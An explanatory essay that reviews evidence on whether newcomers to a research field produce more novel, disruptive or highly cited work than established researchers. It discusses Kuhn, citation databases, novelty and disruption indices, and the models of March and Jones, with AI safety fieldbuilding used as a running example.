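# Do newcomers to a research field produce more novel and impactful work than established researchers?

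## The claim and the different kinds of newcomer

Historians, economists and sociologists of science have long asked whether newcomers or established researchers make the important advances in a field. The answer matters to universities and funders, which must decide how much weight to give a track record. The best-known case for newcomers comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn wrote that those who invent a new paradigm have almost always been "either very young or very new to the field whose paradigm they change".

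Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the theory, methods and model problems that researchers in a field share, and "normal science" to mean the everyday work of solving puzzles within them. He expected newcomers to break with a paradigm because they have not spent years practising its rules and so have little commitment to them. Newcomers would therefore be more likely to notice when the rules had stopped working and to think of new ones.

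Kuhn was more careful than many of the people who repeat him. In a footnote he called the point about youth a cliché, granted that almost any list of great theoretical contributions seems to support it, and said that it "badly needs systematic investigation". His remark is also narrower than the popular version. It concerns the invention of a new paradigm, which is rare and, on his account, usually follows a period when a field's trusted methods have begun to fail. He made no claim about newcomers' ordinary papers. On the same page he has the new idea come to a person "deeply immersed in crisis", so even someone new to the field would already know its problems well.

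People in AI safety research, the study of how to prevent serious harm from AI systems, repeat the claim as a reason to welcome those who have not yet absorbed the field's ideas.

### Beginners, field-changers and outsiders

Kuhn's phrase "very young or very new" covers two groups of people who may have little in common. Broadly, a newcomer is anyone with little or no earlier work in the field, and an established researcher is someone with a sustained record of work there. It helps to divide newcomers further into beginners, field-changers and outsiders.

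A beginner has published nothing before, in any field. In *Beginner's Charm*, Kamal and Baten (2025) give the example of Yann LeCun, whose early doctoral work they credit with laying the foundation for backpropagation, a procedure for training neural networks (others also have claims to it). They measure academic age as the years since a researcher's first publication, and treat an author as a beginner only at age zero. Researchers become early-career a year later and senior from year eleven. Kamal and Baten acknowledge that this measure ignores physical age and prior training. A fourth-year doctoral student with a famous supervisor and a retired engineer writing alone both count as beginners when their first papers come out.

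A field-changer has already published in another field, like a materials scientist who wrote about face masks in 2020. To trace such moves, *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* used a scheme of 21 main fields and 174 subfields and assigned every author a home field, the one in which they had published most. This works well for visitors but less well for people who move permanently, because after enough papers the new field becomes their home field and the method no longer detects the move.

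An outsider is someone outside a field's circle of collaborators, or outside its discipline, however much they know. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an outsider to European mathematics when he wrote to G. H. Hardy at Cambridge in 1913. He was a clerk in Madras, but he was not a beginner, because he had already published in an Indian mathematical journal.

These kinds of newcomer overlap. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) studies people who apply for a doctorate in a discipline other than the one they trained in. They have changed fields in the ordinary sense, but in a count of publications most of them would appear as beginners or not at all.

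One person can also be a newcomer by one measure and a veteran by another. Suppose a mathematician with thirty years of papers in number theory turns to AI safety. She is very senior by academic age but has no record in AI safety. She is also an outsider if she works alone from her old department, but much less of one if she joins an established safety team and writes papers with its members. Now suppose a 23-year-old writes his first paper during a fellowship with that same team. He is a beginner, but a well-connected one. Sorting authors by academic age would put these two people at opposite ends of the scale, while sorting them by their record in AI safety would put them together. Two studies of "newcomers" can therefore disagree without either being mistaken.

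AI safety has many people of both sorts. Much of the work is alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand did by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that recommends working in the field. A field growing that fast has too few senior people to train all its recruits as slowly as older sciences do, so it brings in students and people trained in other subjects through short courses and fellowships. Kairos and Constellation, which run such programmes, estimate that around 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. On the guide's figures, hardly anyone in the field in 2025 could have had eight years of full-time experience, so "established" has to mean far fewer years there than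 it does in chemistry.

### Average papers, best papers and whole fields

The claim that newcomers do better work may mean that a newcomer's typical paper is better than an established researcher's, that newcomers write more than their share of the very best papers, or that a field gains when it lets more of them in. People switch between these claims in conversation, but any one of them can be true while the others are false.

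"Better" also needs defining. A paper is novel if it combines earlier knowledge in an unusual way, and disruptive if later papers cite it instead of the work it built on. High impact usually means many citations. Newcomers could do better on one of these measures without doing better on the others.

To find out about typical papers, one would take every paper in a field and year, including those never cited, and compare the average novelty and impact of newcomers' papers with those of established researchers' papers. Stories about famous newcomers don't help, because there are few stories about the newcomers who failed.

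Kuhn's remark bears on the claim about the very best papers, but it gives only the share of newcomers among the inventors of paradigms, not their share among all researchers at the time. If seven in ten of a field's researchers are newcomers, then seven in ten of its breakthroughs should come from newcomers even if being new makes no difference. This matters a great deal in AI safety, where almost everyone is fairly new. The usual remedy is to use the hit rate, the share of a group's papers that reach the top 5% of their field and year by citations.

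Newcomers can have a higher hit rate than established researchers but a lower average, as an invented example shows. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers in a year, 400 by newcomers and 600 by established researchers, and newcomers write 30 of the top 50. Their hit rate, the share of their papers that reach the top 50, is 7.5%, against 3.3% for established researchers. If each top paper collects 100 citations, each of the newcomers' other papers collects 2, and each of the established researchers' other papers collects 12, then newcomers average about 9 citations a paper and established researchers about 15. A funder looking for a few spectacular results could therefore choose newcomers, while a department that wants dependable work could choose established researchers.

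Whether a field gains from admitting more newcomers is harder to settle, and comparing papers is not enough to settle it. Additional newcomers may differ from those who came before. Their work may replace work that others would have done anyway, or it may prompt established researchers to do better work. Newcomers also need managing. 80,000 Hours describes AI safety as having many early-career people and few seasoned managers, so that experienced staff sometimes have to manage when their strengths lie elsewhere. The newcomers' own citation counts don't reflect that lost time. The most useful evidence would come from an event that changed the number of entrants for reasons unrelated to the field's prospects, such as a new law or a sudden death. Researchers could then compare the whole field's output with that of similar fields the event did not affect.

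### Citation databases and the people in them

Most large studies of newcomers rely on citation databases, which record each publication's authors, their institutions, the journal and the earlier works it cites. Researchers can use these records to find both the works a paper cites and the later works that cite it. Eugene Garfield created the Science Citation Index in the 1960s, and *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (2020) dates the quantitative study of science mainly from then. The main citation databases today are Web of Science, Scopus, Dimensions and OpenAlex. Kamal and Baten used SciSciNet, which draws on OpenAlex and an older Microsoft index and holds about 250 million publication records.

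Papers list their authors by name, and names don't reliably identify people. OpenAlex's *How it's built* describes how software groups names such as "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith" that probably belong to the same person. According to OpenAlex, the software uses six signals: the similarity of the names, shared co-authors, institutions, research topics, citation patterns, and ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. An ORCID match is nearly conclusive, but OpenAlex estimates that publishers supply one for only about 30% of recent works. The result is an author profile, which OpenAlex's *Authors Overview* describes as a set of works from which the database computes nearly everything else about the author. A researcher's first publication year, and therefore whether they count as a beginner, depends on whether the software grouped the right papers.

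Author disambiguation can go wrong by splitting one person's papers across several profiles, which makes a professor with a stray paper under a variant of her name look like a beginner. It can also lump several people into one profile, so that a chemist and an economist who share a name look like one person who changed fields. People who really change fields are probably also among the harder ones to keep in a single profile, because a move can change their topic, co-authors and employer at once, and those are three of the six signals used to match papers to authors.

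*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports one OpenAlex "author", Xiaohong Chen, with 19,030 publications. In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) tested the problem more broadly by checking author profiles against the records that 30 institutions keep of their own staff. Those records confirmed 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex attributed to the matched researchers, and 69.6% of those that Dimensions did. Unconfirmed papers may still be correctly attributed, because the institutions' lists have gaps too. Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, so I would not rely on the difference between the two databases, but both figures are low enough to be a concern.

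These errors do not cancel out in a large sample. Porter points out that lumping mostly affects common names, which cluster by country and possibly by field. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), which deals with Chinese names, adds that lumping concentrates credit in a few profiles, while splitting spreads it thinly. Researchers can remove the worst cases, as Kamal and Baten did by dropping authors with 1,000 or more publications and beginners with ten or more papers in their debut year. They report that their findings hold with or without these authors. But such filters cannot catch a single paper separated from a veteran's profile, because it looks exactly like a debut, and no filter can recover the people who tried to enter a field but never published.

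### Comparing people and comparing one person's papers

Even with perfect records, a study has to choose which papers to compare. The simplest design compares papers by newcomers with papers by established researchers. But the two groups are mostly different people, who may differ in talent, ambition, money or luck as well as in how new they are.

Suppose that Alice averages 40 citations a paper in her home field and 50 when she ventures into a new one, while Ben averages 8 at home and 10 in the new field. Alice writes eight papers at home and two in the new field, and Ben does the reverse. Pool all twenty papers and the ones in the new field average 18 citations, against 33.6 for the ones at home. Entering a new field looks like a bad idea, yet both of them did better there. The pooled figure mostly reflects the fact that Ben, whose papers attract fewer citations wherever he publishes, did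 most of the moving. (The numbers are again invented, and one could as easily choose them to make newcomers look better than they are.)

Individual fixed effects deal with this by comparing each person's papers only with that same person's other papers. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$y_{ip} = \alpha_i + \beta N_{ip} + \varepsilon_{ip}$$

where $y_{ip}$ is the score of paper $p$ by researcher $i$, $N_{ip}$ is 1 if the paper is in a field new to that researcher and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon_{ip}$ is everything left over. The term $\alpha_i$ is the fixed effect, a separate baseline for each researcher. It soaks up whatever stays constant about a person, such as lasting ability or the university where she trained, and leaves $\beta$ as the average difference between a researcher's papers in a new field and the same researcher's papers at home.

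The method removes only what stays constant, and people tend to change field when something else is changing too, such as when they start a new job, a grant runs out, or a subject suddenly becomes fashionable. If that other change also affects how good their papers are, $\beta$ will include that effect.

The method is even weaker for beginners. A person has only one first paper, so comparing it with her later ones mixes up the effect of being a beginner with the effects of being younger, less trained and having fewer contacts. The comparison also leaves out everyone who published only once. Kamal and Baten compared teams that had more beginners with teams that had fewer, rather than following individuals through their careers, and they describe their results as correlations.

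## How novelty, disruption and impact are measured

Researchers calculate impact, novelty and disruption from different parts of the same citation records. Impact depends on how many later papers cite a work. Novelty depends on the sources the work cites, so researchers can calculate it on the day of publication. Disruption depends on whether later papers that cite the work also cite its sources.

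### Citation counts and hit rates

A paper may be heavily cited because it reports a discovery, reviews earlier work or describes a laboratory method that thousands of people use. Papers with more authors, more pages and longer reference lists also tend to collect more citations, according to the studies that *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* reviews. Citation counts are also extremely uneven. The 44,812 articles in that study, all published in *Physical Review Letters* between 1980 and 2002, averaged about 94 citations, but one had 74,187. In a group of a thousand papers, that one paper would raise the average by about 74 citations.

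Raw citation counts also favour old papers over recent ones, and fields with long reference lists over fields with short ones. Researchers therefore normalise the counts by ranking each paper only against others from the same field and year. The hit rate includes this normalisation, so a group whose papers did no better or worse than everyone else's would have a hit rate of 5%. The hit rate only counts whether each paper passes the threshold, so one very highly cited paper cannot distort it.

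Normalising doesn't solve the problem of time, because some work takes years to find its readers. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, followed research articles published in 2001 for 14 years. They counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no paper since 1980 had cited together. They gave each new pair more weight the less the two journals had in common:

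$$\text{Novelty} = \sum_{\text{new pairs } (i,j)} (1 - \cos_{ij})$$

Here $\cos_{ij}$ is the similarity between the sets of journals that papers usually cite alongside each of the two journals. If the sets are nearly the same, $\cos_{ij}$ is close to 1 and the new pair adds almost nothing to the paper's novelty score. Most of the papers (89%) made no new pair. Wang and co-authors called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field.

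Highly novel papers had about 40% higher odds of ending up in the top 1% by citations than papers that made no new pair but resembled them in field, number of references and authorship. They also had about 17% higher odds of falling into the bottom tenth rather than the broad middle. When Wang and colleagues counted citations over less than three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than other papers to be in the top 1%. They moved ahead in the fourth year, and their lead kept growing. Moderately novel papers, those with a new pair but a novelty score below the top 1%, took nine years to move ahead.

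The paper that Wang and her co-authors use as an example took about as long. In 2004, Denk and Horstmann described a way to image brain tissue by shaving slices off it inside an electron microscope. The method later helped researchers trace the brain's wiring, but the paper did not enter the top 1% in biology until 2012.

Highly novel papers had 62% higher odds of being among the papers most cited from outside their own field, but no clear advantage within it. If field-changers and outsiders produce unusually novel work, citation counts that cover only two or three years, or only citations from within the field, will understate its impact. However, the 2001 papers are a single cohort, and several of the findings did not hold in the social sciences and humanities, which the database covers poorly.

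### Unusual combinations of sources

The best-known novelty score comes from Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*. They looked for pairs of journals that papers cite together less often than chance would predict, whether or not anyone had paired them before. For each pair they calculated

$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

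The observed figure is the number of times that papers published in a given year cited the two journals together. The expected figure comes from reshuffling the citation network. For example, a computer takes a citation from a 1980 paper to a 1975 paper and swaps its target with that of another citation from 1980 to 1975. It repeats such swaps many times. Afterwards every paper still has as many references and citations as before, with the same spread of dates, but the combinations of sources are random. Uzzi and his co-authors built ten such networks, each with 302 million citations. The expected value for a pair is its average count across the ten networks, and the standard deviation measures how much that count varies among them. A positive $z$ indicates a conventional pair, and a negative $z$ an unusual one.

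A 1980 chemistry paper on compounds found in cannabis shows why the reshuffling is necessary. It cited 11 articles, which make 55 pairs. One pair joined the journals *Tetrahedron* and *Experientia*. Papers that year cited these two journals together 454 times, against 256 expected by chance. This pairing has a $z$ of 21.55, which makes it very conventional. Papers cited the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* together with *Life Sciences* about as often, 469 times. But this pairing is unusual, because chemists cite the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* so heavily that 3,147 joint citations would be expected by chance.

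Each paper therefore has a list of $z$ scores, from which Uzzi and colleagues took two numbers. The median, or middle score, shows how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile, which they call the tail, is the score a tenth of the way up from the most unusual pair, and it shows whether the paper has an unusual part. A paper that relies on standard sources but brings in a few from somewhere unexpected could have a very conventional median and a tail below zero.

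They applied this to 17.9 million papers from 1950 to 2000. Science turned out to be very conventional. In the 1990s fewer than 3% of papers had a median below zero, and about 41% had a tail below zero. They then sorted the papers into four groups and counted hits, which here means the top 5% of all papers by citations over eight years. The results for 1990 to 2000, in hits per 100 papers, were:

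| | Tail below zero (some unusual pairs) | Tail above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Median in the more conventional half | 9.11 | 5.82 |
| Median in the less conventional half | 5.33 | 2.05 |

The papers most likely to become hits were very conventional except for a small unusual part. Papers with this mix had the highest hit rate in 64% of the 243 fields examined, and the general pattern held when papers were compared only within their own fields. Although these papers had the best odds of becoming hits, they made up only 6.7% of all papers and, on these figures, only about one in eight hits.

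Researchers who change fields may well bring unusual sources, but these were most strongly associated with citations in papers that otherwise relied on the standard literature, which someone on the team presumably had to know. Teams of three or more had an unusual tail in about 50% of their papers, against 36% for people writing alone, so any comparison of newcomers with established researchers has to allow for team size. None of this shows that adding an unusual reference would cause more people to cite a paper. Conventional sources may simply be a sign of a busy topic, where more people are available to cite any paper.

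The score is easy to misread for researchers who change field, because it compares a paper's sources with what everybody cites, not with what its author used to cite. If a chemist moves into ecology and cites only the usual ecology journals, her paper will look conventional even though she has moved far from her earlier work. Pivot size measures that move by comparing a paper's sources with those of the same author's earlier papers.

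The score also uses journals as stand-ins for areas of knowledge. Crossing a disciplinary boundary is often routine. For example, *Human Genetics* and *Nucleic Acids Research* belong to different disciplines in the database, yet their $z$ is 3,386. The method also works poorly for papers that draw heavily on books or conference papers. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's large language models, mainly cites conference proceedings, and researchers who tried to score it gave up for that reason. The same problem will affect much of machine learning, including AI safety.

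Other measures use the text of papers. Some are based on words or index terms that are new to the literature, or on pairs of terms that had not appeared together before. One separates a paper's research question from its method and checks whether the combination is new. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, found no method other than peer review that researchers generally accept across disciplines. They add that nearly every measure captures novelty only relative to the body of work it uses for comparison.

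### The disruption index

Novelty scores describe what went into a paper. The disruption index describes what happened to the paper's sources afterwards. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it in 2017 for patents, and Wu, Wang and Evans applied it to scientific papers in 2019. The index is

$$D = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j + N_k}$$

where

- $N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references,
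- $N_j$ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references,
- $N_k$ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper.

$D$ ranges from -1, when every paper that cites the focal paper also cites its sources, to +1, when none do. Researchers call papers with a negative score consolidating or developmental.

Suppose twelve later papers cite a given paper. Eight of them cite none of its references and four cite at least one. Another 28 papers cite the references but not the paper, so $N_k = 28$ and $D = (8-4)/(8+4+28) = 4/40 = 0.10$. Now suppose the paper had left out a standard reference that everyone in the field cites, so that $N_k$ is only 4. If the twelve citing papers still split eight to four, $D = (8-4)/(8+4+4) = 4/16 = 0.25$.

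The paper's score is now two and a half times as high, although its content and reception have not changed. The effect can be larger, because a shorter reference list also gives later papers fewer references to share. If two of the four papers in $N_j$ had overlapped only through the missing work, they would move into $N_i$, and the score would be $(10-2)/16 = 0.50$.

A smaller $N_k$ pushes any score away from zero, so it makes a consolidating paper look more consolidating, whereas moving papers from $N_j$ to $N_i$ always raises the score. These shifts are large compared with the scores of real papers. Among 41 million articles from 1965 onwards, a $D$ just above 0.02 is enough to reach the top 5%.

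This matters when two groups cite differently. Beginners might write shorter reference lists because they have read less, or longer ones to show that they have read enough. Field-changers might leave out the classic that every insider cites by habit. Any of these habits could make the groups differ in average $D$ even if their work had the same influence. Adjusting for the length of the reference list helps but may not be enough, because some references affect $D$ far more than others.

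Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, show how much can hang on one of them. Citations are so concentrated that the most popular item on a reference list usually supplies most of $N_k$. If $C$ is the number of citations to the paper and $C_{max}$ the number to its most cited reference, then approximately

$$D \approx \frac{N_i - N_j}{C} \times \frac{1}{1 + C_{max}/C}$$

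In the worked example, the first factor is $4/12$. If the 28 outside citations all go to one standard work, the second factor is $1/(1 + 28/12)$, or 0.3, and the product is again 0.10. So $D$ mostly measures whether a paper has displaced one particular predecessor. A modest paper that replaces a rarely cited predecessor can outscore a major one that competes with a heavily cited work, and a paper that opens a new line of work without replacing anything may score close to zero.

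Several variants are meant to fix the index. One drops $N_k$, which gives 0.33 for both versions of the example. Another, DI5, counts a citing paper in $N_j$ only if it shares at least five references with the original. This guards against overlaps that arise only because many papers cite the same famous work.

### Tests against expert judgement

If the index works, papers that experts regard as turning points should score higher than ordinary ones. Lutz Bornmann and Alexander Tekles tested this with 39 papers from *Physical Review Letters* that the journal's editors had picked as milestones. The milestones scored about 0.13 (roughly one standard deviation) higher on $D$ than the journal's other papers, and more than two standard deviations higher on DI5. The gaps remained when Bornmann and Tekles matched each milestone with a similar paper from the same period.

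Citation counts, on a logarithmic scale, separated the milestones better than the disruption index did, by more than three standard deviations. The comparison is not quite fair to the index, because the editors chose the milestones with at least ten years of hindsight and may have looked at citations. But the milestones are an easy test for any measure because they are so exceptional.

Disruption indicators have done worse in tests on less famous papers. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) tested them in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* using 120,179 biomedical papers that specialists had recommended and tagged. Four of the tags, such as "new finding" and "technical advance", indicate something new. Four others, such as "confirmation" and "good for teaching", do not. More disruptive papers should have had more of the first kind and fewer of the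 second. $D$ behaved as expected for five of the eight tags and DI5 for six, compared with an average of four by chance. Papers with higher $D$ had somewhat more "technical advance" tags but slightly fewer "new finding" tags, and the biggest increase was in "good for teaching". These results are not encouraging, but the test is indirect because newness and disruption are different things.

"Cancer statistics, 2010", one of a series of annual reports on how many people develop cancer and die of it, had the highest score in that collection. Thousands of authors cite the latest edition for its numbers and have no reason to look up its sources, so the index can score it as highly as a paper that revolutionized oncology.

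The most favourable evidence for the disruption index, $D$, comes from Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*. They used an earlier survey in which 20 researchers from nine disciplines had named papers that broke with earlier work and papers that developed it. Among the 190 nominated papers, the disruptive group had an average $D$ of 0.21 and the developmental group averaged -0.011. A randomly chosen disruptive paper has a higher $D$ than a randomly chosen developmental one about 83% of the time. However, Wu helped to bring the index into the study of science, so he was partly testing his own measure, and the test again uses papers that experts remembered as clear examples. Comparisons of newcomers with established researchers depend on small differences between ordinary papers, where the evidence for the index is weakest.

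Another problem is that $D$ counts every citation as a sign of intellectual debt. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that many citations do not reflect such a debt, and that the index becomes noisier as a network contains more of them. In their literature review, *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?*, Leibel and Bornmann (2023) call the evidence on agreement with experts "not entirely conclusive". They find that DI5 performs better than the original index, and conclude that the indices are not ready for use in evaluating research. This is a reason not to judge a particular person or grant by $D$. Averaging over many papers reduces random noise, but it does not correct for a difference in citing habits that affects a whole group.

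### Citation windows and missing references

The disruption score also depends on how many years of citations are counted. Liang, Jiang and Hou (2020), in *Same data may bring conflict results*, compared 646 Nobel Prize-winning papers with papers drawn at random from the same journal issues. The prizewinning papers scored lower at first, for about four years in physics and ten or more in medicine. A study could therefore find Nobel papers more or less disruptive than their neighbours, depending on when it stopped counting. Liang and his co-authors recommend waiting at least ten years, rather than the three suggested by earlier work, but most papers on AI safety are not yet that old.

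Papers that a database records without any references are a more serious problem. No later paper can be counted as citing their references, so $N_j$ and $N_k$ are both zero, and a single citation gives such a paper the maximum score of 1. Some of these papers have no references, but often the references are just missing from the database.

Park, Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had grown less disruptive over several decades. Holst and colleagues disputed this in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), arguing that the decline came from incomplete records. Older papers more often lack recorded references, so many of them falsely receive perfect disruption scores. They looked up 100 papers listed without references in SciSciNet, the database that Kamal and Baten used for their study of beginners, and found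 that 93 did have references.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that disruptiveness declined even without these papers. Using SciSciNet's own scores, which exclude them, they found that average disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also found a decline using the statistical model that Holst and his co-authors had designed to remove the problem. They argued that the critics' sample contained many items that are not research, including editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers that Holst's group had checked, 48 were also in Web of Science, which had recorded the references properly for 45.

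The reply makes a strong case for the long-run decline, though it was written by the researchers who first reported it. For studies of newcomers, the more useful lesson is that disruption scores depend heavily on the database. Papers with a perfect score made up 4.3% of the Web of Science sample and 23.1% of the critics' SciSciNet sample. Excluding papers with no recorded references removes the worst errors, but papers with partly recorded references remain, and these have the same effect as the short reference list in the worked example. If newcomers publish more often in journals or countries whose references are badly recorded, they will look more disruptive than they are.

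### Novel papers are usually less disruptive

Li and colleagues studied 41 million papers published since 1965 and found that more novel papers, those with more unusual combinations of sources, tended to have lower disruption scores. This held in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities, in different periods, and for small and large teams.

Their explanation is that the two scores reflect different ways of making progress. Combining distant ideas produces something new that sits beside its sources, and they use the example of a microwave oven with a television in it, which replaces neither. To replace an idea, a paper has to do the same job better, and so it usually stays on the same topic and cites the same literature as everyone else. Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, which laid the foundations of computer science, cited seven works, all of them standard reading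 for a logician. Several of the papers that the surveyed researchers most often named as disruptive show the same thing (here a higher novelty score means more unusual sources):

| Paper | Novelty | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on the structure of DNA (1953) | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Turing on computable numbers (1936) | -13.75 | 0.71 |
| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks (1998) | 46.09 | 0.53 |
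| Kirkpatrick and colleagues on simulated annealing (1983) | 17.36 | 0.29 |
| Nash on non-cooperative games (1951) | 0.05 | 0.28 |

All five papers are in the top few per cent for disruption, but only the one by Watts and Strogatz is also in the top 5% for novelty (a score of 23.4 or higher). Its high scores on both measures show that the trade-off between them is only a tendency. Li and his co-authors conclude that disruption predicts breakthroughs better than novelty does. However, the wording of the survey somewhat favours disruption, because respondents were asked to name papers that departed from earlier work, not papers with unusual combinations.

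The correlation could arise only because some kinds of researcher write novel papers and others write disruptive ones. To check this, Li and his co-authors found 2,461 works that had appeared in two versions, such as a conference paper and a later journal article. When the second version drew on more unusual sources, it tended to be less disruptive. A strength of this comparison is that it holds the authors and the basic idea constant, but it doesn't do the same for the reference list, and revised papers often cite more works. In one pair the list grew from 11 works to 47. A longer list lowers $D$ by arithmetic alone, as the worked example showed, so some of the trade-off may come from the formula. Li and his co-authors recognised this and also tried a measure of novelty based on the subjects of the cited works, but that measure also depends on the reference list.

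Li and his co-authors also report that novel papers get attention quickly, while disruptive papers have their influence later. Wang and her co-authors found that novel papers were slow to be recognized, but they were comparing them with papers that were not novel, whereas Li's group compared the most novel papers with the most disruptive ones. Both findings could hold if novel work catches on more slowly than routine work but faster than work that has to displace a rival. The two groups also defined novelty differently. Wang's group looked for new pairs of journals, and Li's looked for pairs that were unusual but not necessarily new.

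"More innovative" has no single meaning in this research. A finding that newcomers' work is more disruptive is not evidence that it is also more novel. If anything, it is evidence that their work is less novel. Kuhn's claim about people who overturn a paradigm is closest to disruption, since a new paradigm replaces an old one. The common idea that outsiders bring in knowledge from elsewhere is closer to novelty.

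The negative correlation between disruption and novelty also helps in interpreting individual results. If newcomers score higher on disruption and lower on novelty than established researchers, the reason could be that they cite only a few familiar sources. If they score higher on both, against the general pattern, short reference lists are a less convincing explanation.

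## Theories of why newcomers might do better or worse

The usual arguments for newcomers are that they aren't committed to a field's assumptions, have less reputation to lose, and bring knowledge from elsewhere. The usual arguments against them are that a field takes years to learn, and that people who haven't learned it repeat old failures or work on unimportant problems. These could all be true at once, but they don't apply equally to beginners, field-changers and outsiders, and some are more about the progress of a whole field than the quality of newcomers' own papers.

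### Fresh eyes and outside knowledge

Kuhn thought that people who had not spent years practising a field's rules would find it easier to abandon them. March (1991) made a related argument about organisations in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, which distinguishes exploration (trying new possibilities) from exploitation (refining what already works). Exploitation brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so people who learn from experience gradually come to favour it. Each improvement in a familiar method also makes the alternatives less attractive, and people can become so good at an inferior method that they never switch to a better one.

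For example, a researcher with ten years' practice in an old method might get 10 useful results a year from it. A newer method would give her 4 in the first year and 15 a year once she had mastered it. Switching would mean 6 fewer results that first year, so she may never do it. A newcomer who would get 4 in the first year from either method loses nothing by choosing the newer one.

March also simulated how a group learns. His organisation had 50 members and a shared "code" of official beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The code started blank, while each member started with random beliefs. In each round, members adopted the code's beliefs with some probability, and the code moved towards the majority view of the members whose beliefs were more accurate than the code's. Nobody could check the facts directly. Eventually all the members held the same beliefs, but those beliefs were not always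 correct.

In March's simulation, run 80 times for each combination of settings, the group ended up knowing more when its members adopted the code slowly, because the code could learn only from members whose beliefs differed from it. According to *Exploration and Exploitation* (2015), a set of reading notes on the paper, a moderate number of new recruits also helped if members adopted the code quickly. The recruits knew less than the old-timers, but most of what the old-timers knew was already in the code. If members adopted the code slowly, more turnover only reduced what the group knew.

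March's model supports newcomers in a limited way. The code is closer to the truth than the average member, so a recruit who disagrees with it is more likely to be wrong than right. The group gains from having recruits even though most of their objections are mistaken. The model also assumes that the code can identify which members know more than it does. That is easy to program, but scientists who disagree about a theory usually disagree about who understands it best. (Experiments on fixation, the tendency of experts to get stuck on familiar solutions, are a more direct test of whether experience narrows a person's thinking.)

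Newcomers may find it easier to challenge a field's theories because they have no reputation there to protect, while a researcher who is famous for a theory has reasons to defend it. But a doctoral student whose one bold project fails may not get another job in research, whereas a tenured professor can survive several failures. The argument therefore works best for newcomers with a secure position elsewhere, such as an established chemist who tries a problem in biology.

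Field-changers have a different advantage if new ideas are mostly recombinations of old ones. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared this process to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. If everyone in a field knows the same 100 ideas, they can make 4,950 pairs, and over the years they have probably tried the promising ones. A field-changer who has learned 50 of the field's ideas and brings 50 from her old field can make 2,500 pairs that cross the two fields, none of which her new colleagues could have made. If she has learned only 10 of the field's ideas, she can make 500. A beginner who has learned 50 of the field's ideas and nothing else adds no new pairs.

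*Recombinant Growth*, however, argues mainly that growth is ultimately limited less by people's ability to generate new ideas than by their ability to turn the many possible ones into something usable. A researcher who switches fields may supply hundreds of possible combinations of ideas, but someone still has to recognise the few worth pursuing, and that probably takes knowledge of the field.

### The burden of knowledge

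The best-known theory on the other side comes from the economist Benjamin Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008). It starts from the fact that people are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate. If each generation adds to what is known, the next has more to learn before it can add anything. People can respond by studying for longer, which leaves less time for research, or by learning a narrower area, which makes them more dependent on colleagues.

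In Jones's model, each person decides at the start of life whether to become an ordinary worker or an innovator. Innovators choose an area, such as aeroplanes or drugs, and decide how much of its underlying knowledge to learn. If $D$ is the depth of knowledge in the area and $b$ is the share of it that one person learns, then

$$\text{cost of education} = (bD)^{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{rate of new ideas} \propto b^{\beta}, \qquad \beta < \varepsilon$$

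Knowing more of an area brings more ideas, but the effort of learning rises faster than the benefit, so everyone stops learning at some point. In deeper areas, broadening one's knowledge takes more effort, so people learn less broadly.

People in the model can also choose which area to enter, and they crowd into the easier and more promising ones until competition removes the advantage. Expected lifetime income is then the same in every area, and so is the amount people are willing to spend on education. Areas differ instead in how specialised people are. Carrying out an idea requires all the knowledge underlying the area, so if each person has a fraction $b$ of that knowledge, the smallest possible team has $1/b$ members, rounded up.

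In a hypothetical example, a growing economy makes ideas more valuable, so people become willing to learn more over a generation, but the depth of knowledge may grow faster than their willingness to learn.

| | Amount one person learns | Depth of the area | Share one person covers | Team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow area | 30 | 30 | All | 1 |
| Deep area | 30 | 60 | Half | 2 |
| Deep area, a generation later | 40 | 120 | A third | 3 |

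The model therefore predicts that over time, training gets longer, expertise gets narrower and teams get larger. It also predicts that at any one time, deeper areas have more specialized experts and larger teams than shallower ones, but the same amount of training.

Jones found all of these patterns in American patents. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 in 1975 to 2.33 in 1999. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years a decade, and the chance that a solo inventor would switch technologies for their next patent fell by about 6% a decade. Teams averaged 2.91 people for drugs and 1.41 for amusement devices, but the average age at first patent was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories.

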